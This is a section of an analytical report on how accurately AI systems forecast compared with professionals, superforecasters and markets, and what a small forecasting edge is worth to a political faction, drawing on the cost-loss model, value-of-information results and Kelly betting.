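The last result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 60% and giving it 59.8%. Its p-value is 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The bots made no clear progress during the first year but nearly caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

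Individual professionals still have a slight lead. In summer 2026, four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. (A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten.)

In the spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the two teams had almost equal overall scores because the bots often won by larger margins. A faction could likewise out-forecast its rival on nearly two-thirds of questions and have almost no overall edge if it lost by larger margins on the rest.

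In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions, but now thinks they are close. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition that was still running. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such results exhibition matches and thinks the systems' main advantage is how much research they can do. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

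### Superforecasters and market prices

Superforecasters are people Tetlock's research identified by their unusually accurate records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Half the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 when its accuracy was tested against the superforecasters'.

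Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts was becoming less reliable and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

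Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the accuracy of 527 entries with that of the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

The two strongest entries were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by about 0.022 and 0.017. Dominus thinks these two should be tested separately because other people had singled them out beforehand, and on that more lenient test both beat the market. But the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions.

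An edge of 0.02 is as large as the one between the forecasts of 65% and 75% in the earlier example. Combining forecasts may also improve accuracy a little. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but an average of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the system's forecasts must have reflected something the traders had missed.

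These comparisons are all with very good forecasters. A faction whose rival relies on ordinary political advisers might have a much larger edge. Scott Alexander, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), scores an average person at 0, the combined forecast of a crowd at about 25, the best AI system at about 30 and professional forecasters at about 35. He suspects that decision-makers would gain far more from listening to good forecasters at all than from switching to slightly better ones.

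Rivals could also get those gains cheaply. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a commercial AI system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A competing system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. Two factions that paid for different systems might therefore get nearly the same forecast.

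Public tests cannot measure models that companies have not released. One of Alexander's reviewers, who had little inside information, thought AI companies were already basing strategic decisions on advice from such models. A faction with sole access to one might have a larger edge than the published scores suggest.

### How much better forecasts could get

If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, even a far more intelligent system would have only a small edge. Daniel Reeves and co-authors found some evidence for this in 2010, when they compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for sport and 6% smaller for box-office revenue. Reeves thinks AI may level off at or slightly above the standard of the best humans. Alexander disagrees, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond that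 standard.

Alexander's main objection is that the percentages make a useful improvement look trivial. One simple model predicted sports results using only which team was playing at home. Adding the teams' win–loss records reduced its error by 0.8 percentage points, and using a market reduced it by another 0.4. So the market helped half as much as knowing how good the two teams were.

Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and co-authors had considered this, and looked separately at American football games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. The market was still only slightly ahead of the simple model, with an error of 13.0 against 13.5. Alexander was not convinced, because forecasters seem able to beat chance by a wider margin on geopolitical questions. The sports markets' Brier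 score was 0.04 better than that of a constant 50% forecast, while the Metaculus professionals' score was 0.13 better.

But some of that 0.13 comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. Factions in a power struggle do not need help with those. They fight over votes and loyalties that are still in doubt, and each side tries to hide its plans. On the questions that matter most in a crisis, the room for improvement may therefore be closer to the figure for sport.

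Alexander then made three guesses at how accurate the best possible AI could be, each based on a different comparison. Each guess is the average probability that the AI would give to events that went on to happen, on questions that a prediction market priced at 50%. The last two columns below follow from these guesses if the AI is calibrated.

| Assumed size of the AI's lead over the best people | Average probability given to events that happen | Typical forecasts | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
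|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, over other professionals | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| As large as the best chess programs' lead over the best players | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

These estimates are very rough, and Alexander relied partly on AI for the calculations. The second one, for instance, gives Samotsvety a score of 50 and professionals a score of 35. If the AI also led Samotsvety by 15 points, it would score 65. But the 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. Samotsvety's lead over professionals would then be 5 points, and by the same reasoning the AI would score only 45.

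The chess comparison gives the highest estimate of how large the edge could be. Top programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three, and still play the best people evenly. Some readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well because a program can practise against itself millions of times. Alexander replied that the comparison was about how far people are from perfect play, not about how easy it is to build a program that plays perfectly.

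### Why 54% is not a win rate

The 54% figure is the average probability the AI assigned to the events that happened, not how often the AI is right. Suppose the market prices 200 questions at 50%, and the AI assigns 64% to half of them and 36% to the other half. If the AI is calibrated, 64 events from the first group happen and 36 from the second. It assigned 64% to 64 of the 100 events that happened and 36% to the other 36, so the average is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%.

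Someone who always backed the outcome to which this AI gave the higher probability would be right 64% of the time. But the AI could also give an average of 54% to the events that happened by correctly giving 100% to one outcome on 8% of the questions and saying 50% on the rest. Its user would then be right only 54% of the time. Other patterns of forecasts with the same average would make the user right between 54% and 64% of the time.

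So the earlier assumption that faction A wins 55% of its contested decisions is not absurdly high, but it requires an AI at the first of Alexander's ceilings, a rival that forecasts no better than the market, and evenly balanced questions. To win a decision, the faction usually also has to forecast what its own action would change.

On less balanced questions, a better forecast may change nothing. Suppose the market gives a government a 90% chance of surviving a confidence vote, and over many such votes a better forecaster says 97% half the time and 83% the other half. The forecaster has an edge, yet both factions would always expect the government to survive. The extra accuracy would help only a faction deciding how much to risk on the result.

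### From days to years

The test scores mostly come from forecasts over a few weeks or months. Metaculus needs its questions to resolve within a season, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far had the shortest horizons.

Dominus compared two market prices for each of 3,175 ForecastBench questions, one from the day forecasts were due and one from ten days earlier. The later prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier ones 0.0843, so ten days of news improved the score by about 0.008. That is less than half of the edge that Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to have over the market. On these figures, a forecaster that good could be ten days behind on the news and still do better than the market. But about half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%,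 so in most weeks there was little left to learn about them.

When an event is only a short time away and its outcome is nearly certain, good forecasters can be only slightly more accurate than others. In September 2025, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters were 100% sure that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so a forecast of 100% scored a perfect 0, 92% scored 0.006 and 88% scored 0.014.

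Expertise seems to give less of an edge in forecasts over several years than one might expect. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on these.

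In a 2023 study, Tetlock and co-authors examined much longer-range forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 and looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no edge. So an edge can last over a long horizon, but how long it lasts depends on the subject.

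This only partly supports the washing-out view. A faction might foresee slow changes like a rival party's decline years in advance, but gain nothing from the same skill when it tried to predict a split in the army. Alexander adds that some distant questions may be more predictable than they look. For example, someone who understood AI and economics extremely well might already be able to tell whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050.

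The AI systems that caught up with professionals in 2026 don't yet have a long-range record, because their forecasts about 2030 have not resolved. None of these studies compares the same two forecasters at horizons from days to years, so they can't show whether a lead first widens and then disappears, as it did in the earlier toy calculation of doubling errors.

### Forecasting a war as it unfolds

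Military coups are more like wars than interest-rate decisions because events move quickly, several sides react to one another, and much of the news is wrong. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the first days of the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The war started after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised what happened.

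Li and colleagues picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each one, they gave five models only the news articles published before it and asked for probabilities on three to five questions, 42 in all. The questions included whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and whether Britain would join the war. Two researchers read every answer to find the model's final probability.

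On average, the models gave a probability of 0.72 to what actually happened. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always says 50% would score 0.5. Alexander's 54% is the same kind of number, but the two are not comparable as measures of skill, because Alexander assumed evenly balanced questions and some of the war questions were easy. One asked whether attacks on oil tankers could cause significant swings in the oil price.

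The scores varied more between subjects than between models. Questions about energy and markets averaged 0.79, while those about leadership and political signals and those about whether the war would spread both averaged 0.67. The worst results came on 3 March, when nine countries were already involved. On the three questions for that moment, one model scored 0.35 and another 0.42, both worse than answering 50% every time.

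Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash made a familiar mistake when asked whether Britain would join the war. It gave a high probability because opposition politicians were loudly demanding that Britain join. Two other models gave more weight to the fact that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style affect the scores, and treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. They did not ask human forecasters the same questions, so the study shows where the models struggled but not whether they had an edge over humans.

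### Hours

The outcome of a coup may depend on what a few commanders do in a single night, and the tests described here provide very little evidence about forecasts over such a short time. Metaculus questions take weeks or months to resolve, and the market prices that ForecastBench shows to forecasters are ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Some of the moments in the war study fell on the same day, but Li and colleagues gave every question at least a week to resolve.

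Events settled one forecast in the war study almost at once. On 27 February, the models were asked whether the United States would strike Iran or rely on sanctions and diplomacy, and the strikes began the next day. All the models treated war as a serious risk, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did to reports of progress in talks in Geneva. Over the three questions for that day, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. A faction advised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been better prepared than one advised by GPT-5.4, but three related questions cannot show that it would be better prepared next time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 four days later.

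When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, traders quickly concluded that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Keeping calm might be just as useful in the first hours of a coup, when rumours spread quickly. But the superforecasters could draw on a long public record of the Fed's decisions. Few generals have mutinied before, so forecasters would have less evidence to go on in a coup.

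The edge could be larger or smaller over hours than over longer periods. An AI system that takes five minutes to produce a forecast could revise it many times in a night, and less can happen by morning than by next year. But these systems get much of their accuracy from reading large amounts of published material. Alexander's forecast about colds, for example, cited 212 sources. On a given night, the most important fact may be whether a brigade has left its barracks, and a faction with an officer at the gate could know that before any forecasting system did.

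## Whether better forecasts lead to better decisions

A faction gains nothing from a better forecast if it would have done the same thing anyway. Meteorologists use a simple method, the cost-loss model, to work out when a forecast is worth having, and it applies to politics too.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a prime minister can keep a small party in the governing coalition by granting it favours, at a loss of 20. Without them the party may walk out, which would mean a loss of 100. If the chance of a walkout is *p*, doing nothing loses 100 × *p* on average, so the favours are worth granting whenever *p* is above 20%. This threshold is the loss from taking the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

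An adviser now corrects two mistaken forecasts.

| Old forecast | True chance | Old decision | New decision | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | grant favours | grant favours | 0 |
| 18% | 23% | do nothing | grant favours | 3 |

In the second case, the prime minister pays 20 to avoid an average loss of 23. The first correction is larger and improves the expected Brier score by 0.0064, against 0.0025 for the second, but it is worth nothing because both forecasts are well above the threshold. (Accuracy and profit can come apart in markets too, where some accurate forecasters lose money.)

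Two forecasters with the same Brier score can also differ in value. Suppose a rival's adviser always puts the chance of a walkout at 10%. One AI system forecasts 5% half the time and 15% the other half. Another forecasts 9.5% in 99 cases out of 100 and 60% in the other. If both are calibrated, each has a Brier edge of about 0.0025 over the rival. The first system never reaches the 20% threshold, so it is useless here. The second prompts the prime minister to act once in 100 decisions, for a gain of 40, or an average of 0.4 per decision.

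### Why a little information may be worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that, if the information is useful at all, each extra amount must therefore be worth more than the last over some range.

The reason is easiest to see when the decision is about how much to do. A prime minister who knows nothing about the party's mood will choose the number of favours that best suits a rough guess of it. A tiny piece of news changes that number only slightly, and a slight change from the best choice barely affects the result.

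De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, work through an example about insurance that has three cases:

- Someone who thinks the risk is too low to insure gains nothing from a small piece of news, because even bad news would not persuade them to buy.
- For someone who is undecided about buying, the gain is proportional to how far the news shifts their estimate of the risk.
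- For someone who has decided to buy and is choosing how much cover to take, the gain is proportional to the square of that shift. News that shifts the estimate by a tenth as much is worth a hundredth as much.

Radner and Stiglitz's result covers people in the first and third cases, but not those who are undecided. According to *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, the original proof allows only finitely many possible situations and signals about them. The result also requires the best action to change smoothly as information improves.

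The result also depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that on one natural measure, the value of extra information never rises as information accumulates. De Lara and Gossner give an example in which evidence arrives as a steady, noisy stream. The typical shift in belief grows with the square root of the time spent watching, so its square grows in proportion to the time. Even the first minute of watching is worth something to someone choosing how much insurance to buy, but it is still worth nothing to someone far from buying any.

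This is a problem for the compounding view when a faction knows almost nothing about a subject and an AI system adds a little knowledge, as might happen if the faction asked about an obscure colonel. It matters less when the faction already forecasts well and the system slightly improves its forecasts.

### Over many decisions

A faction makes many decisions, and some of them will lie close to their thresholds. The cost-loss model shows how much this helps a faction with better forecasts.

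Suppose every loss is 100 and the costs of precautions range evenly from 0 to 100. Correcting a forecast by 5 percentage points then changes the decision about one time in 20, and each changed decision gains 2.5 on average. Over 400 decisions, the faction would act differently about 20 times and gain about 50 in total, or half of one loss.

Under these assumptions, the average gain per decision is the improvement in the Brier score times half the loss. The best forecasters seemed to have an edge of about 0.02 over market prices, which would be worth 1 per decision. A faction with that edge would need 100 decisions to gain as much as it would lose from one walkout.

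Better forecasts help more when decisions are close. If precautions cost between 40 and 60 to prevent a loss of 100, and the chance of that loss is always near 50%, a 5-point correction to the forecast would change about one decision in four. It would be worth five times as much as it would if costs were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Close decisions may be common in power struggles, because subordinates can settle the easy questions and leave only the close ones to the leader.

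The same model shows why a small improvement is worth more to someone who already forecasts well. The table compares calibrated advisers with one who always says 50%, again with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Adviser's forecasts | Average gain per decision | Gain from the last 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 35% or 65% | 1.125 | 0.625 |
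| 30% or 70% | 2 | 0.875 |

The last step is worth seven times as much as the first. So when two factions are both well informed, a small edge over the other can be worth having, even if the same improvement would be nearly worthless to a faction that knew nothing.

### When the question is how much

Many decisions depend on how large something will be, not only on whether it will happen. A finance minister deciding how much foreign currency to hold needs to know how far prices might rise.

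Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that a good Brier score on yes-or-no questions can hide serious errors in forecasts of quantities. They asked language models both kinds of question about simulated games. At long horizons, the more capable models tended to do worse at giving a range of possible values, although they did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games. They detected accelerating growth and projected it forward, so their high estimates were far too high when the growth stopped.

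The same thing happened with real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. The more capable models did better on series that grew at a steady rate before falling. The problem therefore seems confined to accelerating trends that may suddenly break, but protests and bank runs could be such trends.

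### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

So far the prime minister has known exactly what the favours would achieve. In practice, someone has to forecast that too.

A plain forecast gives the chance of an event, such as the government falling this year. A conditional forecast gives the chance of that event if something else happens, such as a cabinet reshuffle. A causal forecast estimates how much the reshuffle would change that chance, compared with leaving the cabinet alone. A prime minister considering a reshuffle needs the causal forecast, but can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one.

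Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 governments are in trouble. Half of those reshuffle their cabinets, while only 40 of the other 800 do.

| | Reshuffle | No reshuffle |
|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 25 of 100 fall | 40 of 100 fall |
| Not in trouble | 1 of 40 falls | 19 of 760 fall |
| All governments | 26 of 140 fall (19%) | 59 of 860 fall (7%) |

Governments that reshuffle have a 19% chance of falling, compared with 7% for those that don't. These conditional forecasts are correct but misleading, because prime ministers mostly reshuffle when they are already in danger. A reshuffle makes no government more likely to fall, and it greatly helps those in trouble.

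AI systems also give misleading answers of this kind. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a possible American law to pause the training of advanced AI. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the law passed, and 8% if it did not. The first estimate was higher because the model assumed that Congress was very unlikely to pass such a law without some great shock, which would also make a disaster likely. The model did not predict that the law itself would cause disasters.

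One remedy is to compare similar cases, as in the first two rows of the table. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), experts from the Forecasting Research Institute suggest building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. Holding ten yes-or-no facts constant produces 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but fairly easy for an AI system to handle. The method works only if the forecaster knows which facts matter, and in a crisis the most important one may be secret, such as a private promise between two generals.

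FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, tells its system to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. It offers this service only when a specific person will make the decision soon, provides the background, and cannot easily reverse the choice. A president's decision tonight on whether to dismiss a minister might qualify, but a ten-year plan to weaken the courts would not. FutureSearch bases its confidence in the method on the reasoning it has seen the system produce, not on the outcomes of decisions.

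AI systems match the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander reports that the systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested in about late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. The experts expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They planned to have a better measure within a few months.

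### Replaying history in a game

Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. If the prime minister reshuffles the cabinet, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and let both versions continue.

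In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested two changes to a game: turning one civilization into a republic, and giving it 500 gold. They told nine language models about each change and asked for new forecasts. On average, every model's forecasts moved closer to what happened in the changed game. But this only shows that the models did better than they would have by ignoring the change, and Lee and colleagues present it as a demonstration.

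In October, Li, Yu and colleagues published a harder test in *CivWorldBench* (2026). They made eleven kinds of change to saved games, such as adding money or altering one civilization's attitude to another, and compared each changed game with an unchanged copy. They scored forecasts of the size of the effect on a scale where an exact answer earns 1 and always predicting no effect earns 0. Higher is better in every column of the table.

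| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts of quantities | Direction of effect (0 = chance) | Size of effect (0 = "no effect") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of the eleven models but was poor at predicting the direction of a change's effect. Most models predicted the direction better than chance, but nearly all estimated the size of the effect less accurately than if they had always predicted no effect. They overreacted, shifting their forecasts about as much for trivial changes as for real ones.

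Overestimating how much an action will help can lead to a bad decision, even when the adviser is right that it will help. Suppose granting a coalition party favours means a loss of 20 units for the prime minister, a walkout would mean a loss of 100, and the favours do not always keep the party in the coalition. They are then worth granting only if they cut the chance of a walkout by more than 20 percentage points. If an adviser expects a cut of 30 points when the real figure is 15, the prime minister will grant the favours and lose 20 units to prevent an expected loss of 15.

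Causal forecasts have gone much better in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked what effects the researchers would find. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty fairly accurately, with about 80% of results falling inside the ranges they had given an 80% chance.

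A more likely explanation than newer models is that the trials were easier to forecast. Researchers had described them in detail, many resembled earlier studies, and participants in a trial rarely have rivals trying to defeat them. Newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1, which is older than the models in the Freeciv table, also beat both of Vivalt's simple rules. A government choosing between two welfare schemes faces a question like Vivalt's, while one deciding whether to dismiss a popular general faces something closer to Freeciv but has no saved games to work from.

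A model can imitate people convincingly without accurately estimating how an intervention affects them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used data on climate attitudes from 59,508 people in 62 countries. Models that closely reproduced individual answers did not necessarily estimate well how eleven interventions had changed those answers.

### Data and judgement

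Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as machine learning makes statistical predictions easier to produce, data and judgement will limit how well people decide in war. A prediction is of little use without good data and clear judgement, so both become more valuable. Because both are often scarce in war, Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that military AI will make people more important. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, they call the overall effect of easier prediction on decisions "indeterminate".

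The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the argument with an umbrella. An AI system may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying one. In the cost-loss model, the chance of a walkout is a prediction, while the cost of 20 and the loss of 100 are judgements.

Poor judgement can easily cancel out a small predictive edge. Suppose the prime minister puts the damage from a walkout at only 50. The threshold for acting rises to 40%, so the prime minister wrongly does nothing whenever the chance of a walkout is between 20% and 40%. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this mistake loses an average of 2 per decision, twice what a Brier edge of 0.02 would gain.

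The argument about data still holds for the newest systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than a forecast of "no effect" until it was given some tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from earlier games. It then did better than any model working without them. Vivalt likewise found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer. Nobody has a comparable manual for the loyalties of a country's officers.

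The argument about judgement is weaker than it was in 2022, because language models can now suggest options and weigh their drawbacks. According to an article for CSIS, a research centre in Washington, the line between machine prediction and human judgement is likely to blur. Li, Yu and colleagues tested advice from AI models by having one model play Freeciv while others advised it. In 36 games, they compared plans made with advice against plans the player had reviewed alone.

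| Adviser | Ordinary forecasting (% of best possible) | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6 | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5 | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7 | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1 | +0.19 |

The best ordinary forecaster of the four gave the least useful advice. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, and in a separate test over 150 turns, Kimi K3's advice did raise the average score. But individual games show what made advice useful. In one, the player mistook a possible loss for a certain one. Claude Opus 5 corrected the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

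AI systems can already supply some of the judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to provide, though not reliably. But the aim in Freeciv was simply a higher score, whereas a political faction has to agree on what it wants. If half its members want to save the coalition and the other half would welcome an election, they will disagree about how bad a walkout would be, and a more accurate forecast of it will not settle that disagreement.

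## The Kelly betting model and how well it fits politics

Gains only add up in the cost-loss model, but political gains may also multiply, because a faction that wins allies or money can use them in its next contest. The standard model of multiplying gains comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before they become public. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything and double the money on every game. But if it is sometimes wrong, staking everything each time will eventually leave the gambler broke, so the gambler has to decide how much to stake.

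### The stake that makes wealth grow fastest

Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability *p* and stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums, so over many bets the growth per bet settles down to

*g* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Growth is highest where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives 2*p* − 1, the Kelly stake, which is 10% of the gambler's wealth with a 55% chance of winning and zero with a 50% chance.

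At the Kelly stake, growth is roughly (2*p* − 1)²/2 when the edge is small. Growth therefore rises with the square of the edge, so a fifth of the edge gives a twenty-fifth of the growth.

| Chance of winning | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | 3,466 |
| 53% | 6% | 0.18% | 385 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.50% | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 34 |

Growth is very uneven over short periods. After 20 bets, the gambler with a 55% chance of winning each one is behind about 41% of the time. Ten wins and ten losses leave about 90% of the starting money, because each pair of a win and a loss multiplies wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

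Kelly's main result was that the fastest possible growth rate equals the amount of information the wire carries. A perfect wire carries one bit per game and doubles the gambler's money each time. A wire that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.0072 bits per game, so doubling the money takes about 138 bets (1/0.0072).

When the odds are even, growth per bet is about twice the gambler's edge in Brier score. A gambler with the best forecasters' apparent edge of 0.02 could double their wealth about every 17 bets, if the questions were evenly balanced and somebody kept accepting the bets at even money. The same edge brought much slower gains in the cost-loss model. The gambler gains faster because they can bet whenever they disagree with the market, and can stake earlier winnings on each new bet.

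### Staking too much

*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) lists two main criticisms of the Kelly formula: large short-term risk and high sensitivity to errors in the estimated edge. A gambler who starts with 100 and has a 55% chance of winning each bet illustrates both.

| Share staked | Growth per bet | Typical wealth after 400 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 449 |
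| 10% | 0.50% | 741 |
| 15% | 0.37% | 446 |
| 20% | −0.01% | 95 |
| 30% | −1.6% | 0.15 |

Staking twice the Kelly amount removes all the growth, even though every bet is still favourable. After 400 bets, gamblers who stake 20% have an average wealth of about 275,000, but a few extremely lucky ones hold most of the money, and the typical gambler has lost a little.

A faction could make this mistake by being too confident. If it thinks it wins 60% of its contests but really wins 55%, it will stake 20% and see almost no long-run growth. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, warns that investors are more likely to overestimate their edge than to underestimate it. One reason is that a method chosen for its past results often owes some of them to luck. Thorp suggests staking between half and all of the calculated amount. Staking half still gives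 three-quarters of the maximum growth.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives a formula for how far to cut the stake. If *s* is the typical size of real edges and *τ* is the typical error in estimating them, the gambler should stake *s*²/(*s*² + *τ*²) of the calculated amount. Suppose factions' real win rates are typically about 5 percentage points above or below 50%. A win rate measured over 100 decisions also has a typical error of about 5 points, so a faction with 100 past decisions should stake half the calculated amount. With 25 decisions it should stake a fifth, and with 400 it should stake four-fifths. A faction might have a hundred past forecasts of parliamentary votes to check, but it will have fewer forecasts of mutinies, so it should cut its stakes on mutinies further.

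People can overbet even when they know their edge exactly. In the 2023 book *The Missing Billionaires*, Victor Haghani and James White describe giving 61 people $25 each to bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. The Kelly stake was 20% of their current money on each toss. Eighteen people bet everything on a single toss at some point, and 28% of the group went bust.

Even the correct stake brings large losses along the way. Using an approximation that treats betting as continuous, Thorp finds that a bettor staking the full Kelly amount has a probability *x* of ever falling to a fraction *x* of starting wealth. At half the stake, the probability is *x*³.

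| Stake compared with Kelly | Growth compared with the maximum | Chance of ever falling to a half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Full | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 79% | 46% |

Betting half the Kelly stake gives the same growth as betting one and a half times the Kelly stake, but the larger bet carries a far greater risk of heavy losses. This matters for a government with a narrow majority, because it would lose office long before it lost half its supporters.

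### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the fastest growth is not necessarily best for the person betting. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson 2011, first published in 1971), he accepted that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer in a long series of bets. But someone may reasonably care a great deal about the unlikely cases in which the Kelly bettor ends up poor, however long the series.

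A full Kelly bettor has a two-thirds chance of doubling their wealth before it halves. A party leader who thinks halving the party's strength would be three times as bad as doubling it would be good should reject that gamble.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) works through a standard investment model in which the best stake is the Kelly stake divided by a measure of the investor's risk aversion. Someone who values every doubling of wealth equally has a measure of 1 and should stake the full Kelly amount. For someone with a measure of 5, a 55% chance of winning justifies staking only 2% of wealth, which then takes about 385 bets to double, compared with 138 at the full Kelly stake. A cautious faction would therefore gain much more slowly from the same forecasts.

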